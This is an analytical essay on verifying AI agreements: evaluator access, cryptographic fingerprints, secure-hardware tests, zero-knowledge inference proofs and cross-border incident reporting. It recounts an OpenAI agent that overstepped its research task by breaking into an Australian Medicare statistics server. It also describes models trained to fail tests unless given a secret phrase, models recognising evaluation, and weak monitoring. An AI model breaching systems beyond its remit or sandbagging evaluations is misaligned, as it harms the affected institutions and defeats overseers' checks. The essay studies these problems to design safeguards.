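Counting chips and re-running samples of training can help show that a developer trained a model as it declared. Under an agreement on capability thresholds, someone must also confirm that the model took the agreed test, that it passed, and that it is the model now in use. Developers have good reasons not to show an inspector everything. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can strip out its safeguards. Details of the training would help a competitor catch up, and if an army also uses the model, the training data may contain military secrets.

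An inspector can learn whether a model passed a test without seeing its weights. Cryptographers have spent decades developing ways to prove a fact without revealing the information behind it, and researchers are now applying these methods to large AI models. The methods suit narrow questions with a definite answer, but open-ended questions, such as why an agent misbehaved, still require people who can investigate inside the company.

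### What evaluators can learn from different kinds of access

Many outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. This can prove that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one. The answers also don't identify the model that produced them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that a provider could pass a request to a cheaper model without the user noticing, and that evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

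Evaluators with access to a model's weights and internal activity can look for signs that it recognises when it is being tested. They can also train it briefly on a dangerous task to see whether a hidden ability appears. If a serious attempt to draw out the ability fails, the claim that the model lacks it becomes much stronger. However, the weights don't show whether the company's monitors were running at a given time.

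Evaluators need training records, incident logs and interviews with staff to support claims about how a developer trained a model and how well its safeguards work in practice. Some questions require several kinds of access at once. For example, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data to find out why agents misbehave, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

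In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

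### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An earlier METR review shows how much can depend on documents the public doesn't see. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its main claims included that the models were unlikely to have strong concealed abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment Anthropic knew about.

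Jurkovic and colleagues at METR read the internal version of that report but no other internal company material. In a review published in October, their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Because the conclusion rests on limited capabilities, it weakens as models become more capable and is little evidence of low risk from the models Anthropic has built since.

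The withheld material affected METR's reasoning more than its verdict. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, a government that read only the public version would have had no warning that it was trusting the monitoring too much.

METR found a similar gap when it had wider access for its November review of another part of the report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private one, but it hid how close the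 company was to the twofold threshold.

Evaluators can reduce the damage from redactions by disclosing whether the redacted information mattered to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says at the start that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know where it considers the redactions important.

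### Fingerprints that bind a developer to one model

A cryptographic fingerprint is a short string of characters that software computes from a file, here the model's weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, or to work back from the fingerprint to the weights. A developer that hands over a fingerprint before a test therefore commits itself to one model while revealing almost nothing about it.

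Fingerprints are easy to compute, and software developers have used them for decades. A fingerprint identifies a file, but it doesn't show that the file produced the test answers or that the company's servers are running it. Even a harmless change, such as compressing the weights to save memory, produces a new fingerprint, so an agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test.

### Secure hardware that runs the test

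A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read what is inside. Developers and evaluators could use one to run a test in which neither sees the other's secrets:

1. They agree on the testing software, which both can inspect.
2. The hardware loads the software, computes its fingerprint and signs it with a secret key from the factory.
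3. Each side checks the signature. The developer then sends the key that unlocks its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the key to its encrypted questions.
4. The hardware runs the test and releases only the score, signed together with the fingerprints of the model, the software and the questions.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a system of this type that also publishes the signed results in a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using passed. Its prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, which shows that the approach is feasible but not that it would withstand a determined attack. The hardware runs the test without having to construct a mathematical proof of the computation, so a long test should take much less computation than it would with such a proof.

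However, everyone has to trust the chip. Its manufacturer might keep a copy of the signing key, and whoever has the machine can take their time attacking it, as the student who broke Intel's security module did. Two companies in the same country may accept these risks, but a state probably won't if its rival designs the chips.

### Proofs that the right model gave the answer

Cryptographic proofs remove the need for a trusted chip. The developer runs the model on its own machines and attaches a proof to each answer. The proof is extra data that anyone can check against the model's fingerprint, and the check fails if a different model wrote the answer.

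This is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B with 10,000 rows and columns takes 10^12 multiplications by the usual method. Someone who wants to check a claimed answer C can pick a random list r of 10,000 numbers and see whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

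That takes only about 3 × 10^8 multiplications. If r comes from a large enough range, a wrong C will almost never pass. Proofs for AI models use related ideas, but they must also hide the weights from the checker. The developer therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the equations hold for the numbers behind its fingerprint without disclosing those numbers. *NANOZK* splits the task into a separate proof for each of the model's layers.

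Until recently, such proofs were far too slow. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint in which proving each token from a model with 8 billion parameters took 150 seconds on one processor core. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Using one H100 chip, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At about 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

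According to Help Net Security, preparing the model's fingerprint takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in around 20 seconds. The developer does most of the computing, since the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Proving a test of 2,000 such requests would still take one H100 only a little over five hours.

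Text length is a bigger obstacle than cost. FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) at a time. In the AI safety institutes' hacking tests, agents could use 2.5 million tokens in a single attempt. The start-up Attestable reports a limit of about 16,000 tokens for its own system but has not published its code.

FlashProve also proves answers from a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Models in normal use do neither. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with normal arithmetic matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. Either the developer would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the checker would have to tolerate mismatches, which would give a dishonest provider some room to alter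 replies.

Rival states would also worry about what a proof reveals. Infobae notes that the proof hides the weights but not the architecture, and that the time it takes to generate could leak information about the weights. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype and that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

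### A test agreed between two rivals

Imagine that states A and B agree not to release any model that completes more than 20% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. A company in A has a new model. B wants to know that the model is within the limit, but A doesn't want B to obtain the model or learn which attacks it is good at.

The company first gives both governments a fingerprint of the weights and of the software and settings around them. Each government writes half of the attacks in secret and gives the other a fingerprint of them, so neither can change its attacks later. They agree on the testing software and on a single output, "pass" or "fail".

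Neither side will want to run the test on the other's premises. B could take apart any machine in its territory to get the weights, and the company could tamper with machines in A. The two sides might choose a neutral site with guards from both states. They could also draw the chips at random from a large stock and dismantle some of them, so that anyone who had altered the chips would risk being caught.

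Using proofs instead would let the company run the test on its own computers. But the company would then see B's tasks, and B could not reuse them. If B graded the answers, it would learn how to carry out every attack the model had solved, so the grading would have to be part of the proof. Because today's proofs can only cover computations far shorter than a simulated attack, A and B would have to rely on secure hardware for now.

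| Stage | What A and the company see | What B sees | How A or the company could cheat | How B could cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | The weights, A's tasks and the fingerprint of B's tasks | B's tasks, and fingerprints of the model and A's tasks | Submit a weaker model than the one it will release | Write easy tasks so that the model exceeds the limit |
| Test | The testing software and the result | The testing software and the result | Train the model to fail on purpose, or tamper with the chips | Hide code in the software that leaks secrets |
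| After release | The model and its use | Replies, with proofs on request | Switch models, or add tools that make the model more dangerous | Accuse A of a switch that never happened |

The single output limits what B could steal. "Pass" or "fail" carries one bit of information and an exact score out of 1,000 carries about ten, far too few to reveal weights that fill trillions of bits. But if B had hidden the right code in the software, ten bits could reveal which of 1,000 known software flaws the model exploits best. Both sides therefore need to inspect the software and limit the number of retests.

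To detect a switch after release, B could buy access as an ordinary customer and demand proofs for randomly chosen replies that it had already received. If 2% of replies came from another model, 150 demands would expose at least one of them about 95% of the time, provided the company couldn't tell which customers worked for B. At FlashProve's rates, proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the company's computing costs. This method would work only for short replies from the whole-number version.

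Deliberate failure is much harder to catch. The company could train its model to fail at cyberattacks unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. The fingerprint would match, the hardware would run the test correctly, and the signed result would show that the model failed, even though it could carry out the attacks. The agreed software could partly address this by briefly retraining the model on similar attacks, inside the secure hardware, before testing it. That would give B some of the benefit of access to the weights without letting anyone from B see them. Retraining would not reveal a second model that the company never submitted, though checks on computing power, and only those, might.

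### Whether inspection helps the wrong people

Companies and governments can object that inspectors will learn things that help rivals or make AI more dangerous. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, used this argument to defend the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment of the company's research speed. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that disclosing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

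The objection is reasonable for training methods, which a competitor could copy at once, and for the details of biological tests. It is much weaker for a signed test result. Companies also have a commercial reason to call information dangerous, and NDTV reports that information they regard as crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks. An outsider who can't see a redacted passage can't tell whether the company removed it for safety or for commercial reasons.

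The usual reply is that information barriers, which release a conclusion but not the underlying material, can limit the danger. The secure hardware in the example is one such barrier. Anthropic's arrangement with METR relies on people instead. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators are bound by agreements and work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it.

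Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas AI companies, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, accept evaluators voluntarily and largely control what they see. Independence is also a problem. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group. METR, by contrast, depends on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

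Barriers that rely on people are much weaker between rival states, because each would expect the other's inspectors to report everything to their own government. Rival states would have to rely mainly on technical barriers, which can only be used to answer questions that both sides have written down in advance. METR came to doubt Anthropic's monitoring by reading examples, which it could not have done through a device that reports only "pass" or "fail". Rival states could each place evaluators inside their own companies to look for unexpected problems and exchange only the conclusions, but each would then have to trust evaluators whom the other had chosen.

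## Reporting serious incidents across borders

Tests and inspections will miss some failures, and an AI system run from one country can then cause trouble in another before anyone there knows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the company told the government nearly 12 weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic have since told Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such cases, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

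### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server of the statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file.

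The portal holds only aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's security team found the break-in, which Australia's own systems had not detected, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after it arrived.

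OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the report took 9 more to reach the officials who coordinate a response. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days, and sending the report directly to those officials would have shortened only the 9. The 54-day delay, the longest, came from a monitoring failure on both sides.

### Decisions that a reporting system needs

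Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven dimensions of such a system, starting with its policy goal. A system for learning from mistakes needs many reports, including minor ones, while a system for emergencies needs a few reports very quickly. The designers then have to settle at least these questions:

- What counts as an incident? Wei and Heim include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Near misses can reveal a weakness before anyone suffers from it, but a duty to report every blocked request would swamp a regulator. The agent's failed attempt on the health institute's data was arguably a near miss. When the government announced the breach, Marles described the agent's contact with the institute's website as "entirely normal".
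- How should severity be graded? The Medicare breach was minor if the measure is the harm done. It was more serious if the measure is what the same agent might have done on a server with patient records, but that grade depends much more on opinion.
- Who reports? Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Only OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach, so a system that relied on victims would have missed it. A system that relied on developers would miss cases that they overlook or prefer not to report.
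- Who receives the report? It could go to the developer's government, the victim's government, an international body or all of them. Each recipient needs a staffed contact point.
- How fast must it arrive? Early reports contain mistakes, and late ones leave a flaw open. The usual compromise is a short first report with updates.
- What stays confidential? OpenAI's email described a flaw that other attackers could have used until the agency fixed it, so immediate publication would have been dangerous. But other countries can't learn from a report that nobody shares with them.

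Fear of punishment also affects how much companies report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

### The OECD framework and the EU rules

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's common form for describing incidents. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the operation of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

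The form has 29 items, of which seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and its developer are optional. This makes it easier for members of the public to report, since they may not know which model was involved. But if agencies in two countries left those items blank, nobody could easily tell whether their reports described the same agent.

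The AI Act's *Article 73*, one of two separate EU reporting duties, requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty will have little practical effect for now, because a July 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

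Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to show how they will comply, sets the reporting deadlines in days.

| Decision | OECD framework | EU code for general-purpose models |
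| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts | Incidents and hazards | Serious incidents, with near misses only as supporting data |
| Severity | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster | Deadlines vary with the type of harm |
| Who reports | Anyone | The developer |
| To whom | National authorities, or the OECD's incident monitor once it accepts submissions | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
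| How fast | No deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Follow-up | Optional | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Confidentiality | Sharing between countries, within privacy, intellectual property and security laws | Reports go to regulators, with any redactions that EU law requires |

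The EU and OECD reporting systems are compatible in principle. In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) said it would align with the OECD framework wherever possible. A regulator could collect EU reports under legal deadlines and share the basic facts in the OECD's format.

### Would anyone have had to report the breach?

The Medicare breach might not be an incident under the OECD's definitions. Nobody was hurt and no service stopped, so it qualifies only if reading internal files and writing to a server count as harm to property or a breach of protected rights. If they don't, the breach was at least a hazard, as was the failed attempt on the health institute. OpenAI, the Australian agency or an outside researcher could have filled in the form for either event, but none of them had to. The OECD's monitor was designed to find incidents in news reports, and the breach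 was not public until the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it on 24 September.

Article 73 would not have required a report either, because the agent was part of an internal test and was not a high-risk product on the EU market. The breach also happened in Australia, so no member state's authority would have received the report.

The code for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring notice. Its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. If the breach qualified, a company following the code would have reported it by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI contacted Australia. OpenAI's need to validate the facts would have been a weak excuse for missing that date, because the code applies even when a company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its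 model was involved. The first report can be incomplete, and the root-cause analysis can follow later.

The EU AI Act does not clearly define how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026), so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach qualified. OpenAI notified the AI Office of that breach but filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers disclosed the RubyGems activity and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, which OpenAI said it could not confirm. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents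 may not be.

It is also debatable whether the duty covers a breach outside the EU by an agent that OpenAI used only internally. The code covers a model's whole life cycle and versions without safeguards, which suggests that it does. Even on the broadest reading, however, OpenAI would have reported to the AI Office. The office might have known in August, but Australia would still have had to wait for OpenAI's email or for the Commission to pass on the news.

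Reporting duties seem to have some effect. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about hacking incidents in July before the public knew. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, but that the length of the reporting period was still unclear.

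### Telling an accident from an attack

OpenAI told Australia who had entered its system and that the intrusion was unintended. A state that discovers a foreign agent by itself has to work out who was responsible and whether they intended it, which is the attribution problem. Network records may show which machine the agent connected from, but the agent could have rented that machine or broken into it. Even if investigators identify the company that built the model, a customer might have been running it. An agent that goes too far while pursuing a harmless task can also use the same techniques as one sent by a spy agency.

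The best evidence of intent is the agent's instructions and the record of its run, which the operator holds. An ally may accept that evidence, but a rival may suspect that someone wrote it afterwards. The operator could reduce this suspicion by depositing cryptographic fingerprints of its logs with a neutral party every day. That would show that nobody had altered the logs after the deposit, but not that they were complete or accurate when deposited.

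A prompt notice from the other government helps a security agency tell an accident from an attack, but how much depends on how often attackers would lie. Suppose the agency expects one in ten intrusions of a certain type to be accidental. It thinks the other side would send a notice after 80% of accidents and a false notice after 10% of attacks. In 100 intrusions, it would expect 8 honest notices and 9 false ones, so a notice raises the probability that an intrusion was accidental from 10% to only 47%. If attackers sent false notices just 1% of the time, that probability would rise to about 90%.

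Timing matters for the same reason. An undetected attacker has little reason to come forward, so a notice is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has found anything than if it comes only after the victim complains, when it looks like an excuse.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the possibility of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would then assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

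### The US–China talks of 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May, but did not formalise it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that relations over AI then worsened. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation, and China called the accusation groundless. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

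The leaders approved the idea at a summit in Washington later that week. On 26 September both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). InfoCom points out that the White House text did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

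The two governments use different names for the subject. The White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the leaders had agreed to use it. Beijing's statement uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", which stops short of adopting it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same week as the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments would have to decide which operations are major and what the human must do.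 The understanding is broader than the two countries' 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The published accounts give no opening date for the incident channel. The leaders are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

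### What the channel could and could not do

War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the channel should be judged as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals), not as arms control. The channel does not limit anyone's AI development and has no means of verification or enforcement. Either side could stay silent about an incident, send a misleading account or stop answering. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European confidence-building agreement.

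The meaning of "incident" is also unsettled. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The disagreement over names could make this worse, because an official who wanted to avoid reporting could claim that an ordinary agent was not "super intelligence". The governments could start with an event both can observe, such as an agent run from one country gaining unauthorised access to a computer in the other. A breach like the one in Australia would qualify, and nobody would have to establish intent before sending a notice.

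A harder problem is that the US and Chinese governments may not know what their own companies know. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have reporting laws. The US government's AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has wide powers over its companies but divides oversight among several bodies, some of which have too few technical staff. Many of China's best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs.

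If the OpenAI agent had broken into a Chinese portal in June, the channel would have been useless for the first 54 days because OpenAI did not know about the break-in. For the next 29 days, the US government would have depended on the company choosing to tell it. Lee and Hedlin therefore want both countries to fix their domestic rules, with the United States setting binding requirements for testing frontier models and China dividing responsibilities more clearly.

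Governments may also be reluctant to share what they do know, since a useful warning can reveal what a model can do. After the September summit, Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

There is still a good case for the channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok quote, argues that the two sides need only recognise that both are vulnerable, and don't have to trust each other first. Agreed contacts and procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, when a misjudgement is most dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, during the Cold War, and Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

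The lack of verification also matters less for a warning than for a promise to limit AI. If the United States tells China which server an AI agent entered and when, China can check its own records, fix the flaw and shut the agent out, even if it doubts the explanation. Reporting minor incidents would help too, because each side could learn how reliable the other's messages are before a serious incident occurs.

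## Turning an agreed problem into cooperation

The US–China incident channel went from a public proposal to a joint announcement in six days. Only two governments had to agree, and neither promised to limit anything. Joint action by many states usually takes much longer. It tends to start from a technical finding, and each later step requires more than that finding.

### From a finding to a binding rule

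| Step | What has to be true first | How far the control of AI agents has got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a shared assessment to an agenda | The forum's mandate covers the problem, and a government is willing to raise it | France took it to the UN Security Council in September 2026 |
| From an agenda to a political statement | Enough governments accept the same wording | Two statements since September, without the United States or China |
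| From a statement to joint research or testing | The partners have models, staff and tests that they can safely share | AI safety institutes have tested agents together, without China |
| From joint work to common standards | Separate teams get the same result and agree on what it means | The institutes' network plans guidance on agents |
| From standards to binding rules | Someone can check compliance, and the states that matter prefer a rule to no rule | EU law covers parts of the problem, but no treaty does |

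Getting AI onto an agenda has become easy. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the forum affects how states frame the problem and what they can discuss. The Security Council deals with threats to peace, so France argued that AI was spreading dual-use expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry. The Council can also discuss military AI, which the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue are barred from doing.

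Governments find it harder to work together than to agree on a statement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which states endorse a common goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 was an example of coordination, while the American and British institutes collaborated when they tested a model together. A government can coordinate without giving anyone access to its laboratories, which helps explain why there are more declarations than joint tests.

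States can take the steps in a different order, but if they skip one, they usually have to return to it later, under more pressure. The EU, for example, made incident reporting compulsory before anyone had clearly defined how serious an incident had to be to require a report.

### Which problems rivals can work on together

Rivals have shared sensitive technology before when it suited both. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

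Bucknall and colleagues suggest judging a proposed project on AI safety by four risks:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival more than it helps the country sharing its work.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

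They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on research into verification and shared protocols than on building shared infrastructure or developing evaluations. They do not assess research on misuse separately, but their comments on biological and cyber testing show how they would assess it.

| Risk | Verification methods | Evaluation | Misuse research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More capable AI everywhere | Low for checking declared computing power | Low, though developers may train towards a hard test | Higher, because a measure of a dangerous ability can guide someone building it |
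| A rival gains more | Low if both sides already know the facts being checked | High for techniques that draw out a model's best performance | High, for the same reason |
| Exposed secrets | High if the method depends on chip designs or access to data centres | Low for tests of bias, high for tests of hacking | High, because the work needs details of weapons or national infrastructure |
| Chance to do harm | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Low for shared questions, higher if partners get access to models | High if partners exchange dangerous methods |

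How much sensitive information joint research on verification would reveal depends on the method. Confirming how much computing power a developer used does not reveal how to build a better model. Designing a monitor that sits inside a chip may require one side to explain the chip's weaknesses, which is a reason to prefer devices that work separately from the chip. Developing the tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make back doors harder to hide. A real inspection would reveal more than the research that led to it.

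Measuring a model does not improve it, but evaluators also look for ways to get the most out of a model, and these techniques can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Rivals can avoid sharing most such techniques by working together on statistical methods, tests in several languages or the problem of leaked test answers.

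Research on AI misuse is the least suited to cooperation between rival countries. To estimate how badly AI could damage a country's electricity supply, for example, researchers need detailed knowledge of that supply, which no government would give a rival. Countries may still be able to coordinate. Each could test its own models on secret tasks, follow a common protocol, and share only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold.

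The four risks cover only the downsides of cooperating, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits to later research. A project may be safe to share because it is unimportant. Misuse research carries the most risk but might also prevent the most harm, so finding that a subject is risky is a reason to look for a more limited form of cooperation before giving up on it.

### Technical work before a treaty

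Seismologists spent years preparing to monitor a nuclear test ban that governments had not agreed to. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. The group had to work out how countries could exchange seismic data to detect underground explosions, while the decision to stop testing was left to governments.

The method relies on physics that every country can check. An explosion sends waves through the ground, and the differences in their arrival times at several stations show where it happened. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake usually comes from rock sliding along a fault. As a result, when both send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion tends to produce weaker waves along the surface than the earthquake does.

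In 1978 the group proposed a network of about 50 stations. It ran large international trials in 1984 and 1991, and began a third in 1995. The United States and the Soviet Union also tested methods directly in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. When negotiations on a full ban began in 1994, diplomats had more than 17 years of technical work to draw on. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was ready for signature in September 1996.

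This is a good argument for starting research on AI verification now, before leaders want an agreement. But the comparison fails in several ways.

Seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion in another country, but training a model produces no signal that a foreign station can pick up. Counting chips and looking for large data centres come closest to seismology because both depend on physical objects, but neither shows what the chips are computing.

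AI capabilities also change over time. An explosion of one kiloton produced the same tremor in 1996 as in 1976, so the seismologists' early measurements stayed useful. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR recently measured, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years, and tests designed at the start would be far too easy by the end.

Governments owned the nuclear weapons and could order their own laboratories to cooperate. Private companies own most frontier AI models and would lose money if a rule delayed a release. A nuclear test ban also cost the civilian economy almost nothing, while a limit on AI might hold back medicine or software that people want.

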